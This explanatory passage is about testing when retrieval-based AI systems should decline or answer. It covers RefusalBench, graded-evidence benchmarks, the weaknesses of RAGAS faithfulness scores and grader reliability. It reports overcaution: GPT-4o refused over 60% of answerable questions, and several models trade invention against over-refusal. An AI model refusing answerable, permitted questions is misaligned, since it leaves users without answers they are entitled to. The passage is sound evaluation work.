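Missing pages are only one reason to decline. *RefusalBench*, from October 2025, tests six. Its developers, at Carnegie Mellon University and Amazon, wrote 176 recipes for turning an answerable question and its passages into a defective case. Each kind of defect comes in three strengths. The medium and high versions call for a refusal, but the low version is a minor flaw that a competent model should see past, so it measures over-refusal. Hospital questions can follow the same pattern:

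| Kind of defect | The model should decline | The model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Two hospitals are called North, and the question doesn't say which | The question also names the town |
| Contradiction | Two pages give North's 2024 wait as 9 weeks and 11 weeks | A note says that 9 weeks corrects an earlier draft |
| Missing information | The user asks for East's 2023 wait | The user asks whether East's wait was shorter in 2024 than in 2022 |
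| False premise | The user asks why North's wait rose, when it fell | The user asks whether North's wait rose |
| Wrong level of detail | The user asks about children, and the table covers all patients together | The user asks for the fall as a percentage, and the table gives weeks |
| Opinion or prediction | The user asks which hospital is nicest | The user asks which of the three had the shortest wait |

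Four models drafted the cases, and a case went into the test only if all four approved it. Requiring all four to agree mattered because the models approved 91.0% of their own single-document cases on average but only 82.1% of one another's. An expert checked 180 cases from each part of the test and accepted 93.1% of those with one document and 88.3% of those with several.

The developers tested over 30 versions of models from 2024 and 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best refusal accuracy on single documents, at 73.0%. DeepSeek-R1 had the best on several documents, at 47.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.1%. The scoring is strict, because a refusal counts only if the model also gives the right reason from the list. Claude Sonnet 4 also helped to draft and approve the cases and graded the single-document replies, so its lead there deserves some caution.

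GPT-4o's results show why invention and over-refusal should be measured together. On single documents, it failed to refuse only 4.3% of the time, which would look excellent if only invention were measured, but it also refused over 60% of the questions it should have answered. Across the models, the two errors had a correlation of −0.78, so models with fewer of one usually had more of the other. The trade-off varies by model, though. In the test by Do Rosario and colleagues, OpenAI's product answered only 22.2% of the gap questions while declining just 3.3% of all questions. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but a builder need not accept GPT-4o's rates to get a cautious system.

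*RefusalBench* states in its summary that neither larger models nor longer reasoning improves performance. Its detailed results support this for reasoning, which added less than one percentage point for Claude Sonnet 4, but are mixed for size. Llama 3.1's refusal accuracy roughly tripled from the 8-billion-parameter version to the 70-billion-parameter one, while Qwen 1.5's stayed below 17% at every size.

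The models often detected a problem but gave the wrong reason for it. They labelled many different problems "missing information" and almost never identified when the material was at the wrong level of detail. The right next step depends on the reason. If the question is ambiguous, the model should ask the user to clarify it. If two sources contradict each other, it should check both, and if information is missing, another search may be justified.

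*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 leading models on more than 3,500 questions and found that even the best still struggled to tell whether the uncertainty came from the question or from their own limits. The hospital system needs to make this distinction to choose between replying "the question could mean two hospitals" and "I couldn't work this out". A test set can check whether it chooses correctly by recording the expected reason.

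#### Evidence in five grades

A test that sorts evidence only into sufficient and insufficient could easily mislabel the cases in the table's last column. Zhang and Wu's Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark (2026) uses five levels. According to Mohammadi, one level is partial support from which the model can still infer the answer, and models tested on the benchmark answered too often when the evidence conflicted.

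With graded evidence, a builder can plot the share of questions the system attempts at each level. A good system would keep answering as long as the answer follows from the evidence, then stop. A system that stops as soon as the evidence looks incomplete is over-refusing, and one that keeps answering when the evidence conflicts is guessing. These two systems could have the same average score on a two-way test.

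### Why a faithfulness score can punish the right reply

Many builders already use the faithfulness score in RAGAS, which is the share of a reply's statements that the retrieved material supports. This works for a reply that consists of facts from the material. But a statement like "the table has no figure for West" describes the table without being written in it. In Mohammadi's pilot, RAGAS counted such admissions, advice, and arithmetic on the supplied figures as unsupported.

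Suppose a user asks how far North's wait fell, why it fell, and how long patients waited at West. A good reply might score like this:

| Statement in the reply | Marked as supported? | Sound? |
|---|---|---|
| North's median wait was 9 weeks in 2024. | Yes | Yes |
| That is three weeks less than in 2022. | No, because it takes arithmetic | Yes |
| The table gives no reason for the fall. | No, because the table doesn't state this | Yes |
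| The table has no figure for West. | No, for the same reason | Yes |

The reply gets 25%. Its first sentence alone would get 100%, though it answers none of the questions. A builder who tunes a system to raise this score could teach it not to calculate and not to admit gaps.

In Mohammadi's sample of 20 replies, no cut-off on the RAGAS score separated the 5 clean replies from the 15 with an unsupported claim. RAGAS agreed with his verdict on 15 of the 20, as many as a program would match by marking every reply as faulty. He thinks RAGAS measures what it was designed to measure, but that this is a poor match for the task.

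A faithfulness score is still useful if a grader first decides whether the reply answers or declines each part and compares that decision with the label in the test set. The score then applies only to factual claims in the answered parts, with an instruction to count correct arithmetic on the material as support. Including the coverage note in the material may also help, because a note that lists the hospitals in the table supports the statement that West isn't among them.

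### Checking the grader

Most of these tests use a grading program to decide whether a reply is an answer or an abstention, and a fault in it can invalidate both rates. In a trial run, Do Rosario and colleagues found that their grader was failing silently and that its fallback would have counted every abstention as a wrong answer. Running a few obvious answers and abstentions with known labels through the grader before each test would expose such a failure.

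Using several graders is safer than using one, particularly for close calls. Do Rosario and colleagues used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as graders, which all agreed on 98.9% of replies. Usage limits left some replies with only two graders, and 12 results were based on tied votes. The third vote later reversed all 12, ten of them in favour of the researchers' own product.

Such high agreement is realistic for short facts with one right answer. It is much harder to reach when the grader also has to notice a dropped "most" or an added claim. In Mohammadi's pilot, changing the judge erased the difference between two models. His own labels matched the judge's on 28 of 30 parts under an early set of rules, but on only 18 of 30 after he added a verdict for answers that add an unsupported claim. Figures from before and after a change in the rules aren't comparable, so the builder has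 to regrade the old replies under the new rules.

The replies themselves can also change. Mohammadi found that setting a model's randomness to zero made its replies consistent within a day but not from one day to the next. One test case produced the same verdicts in 9 of 10 runs, then the opposite answer in all three runs six days later. A builder comparing two prompts should run each several times, all on the same day.
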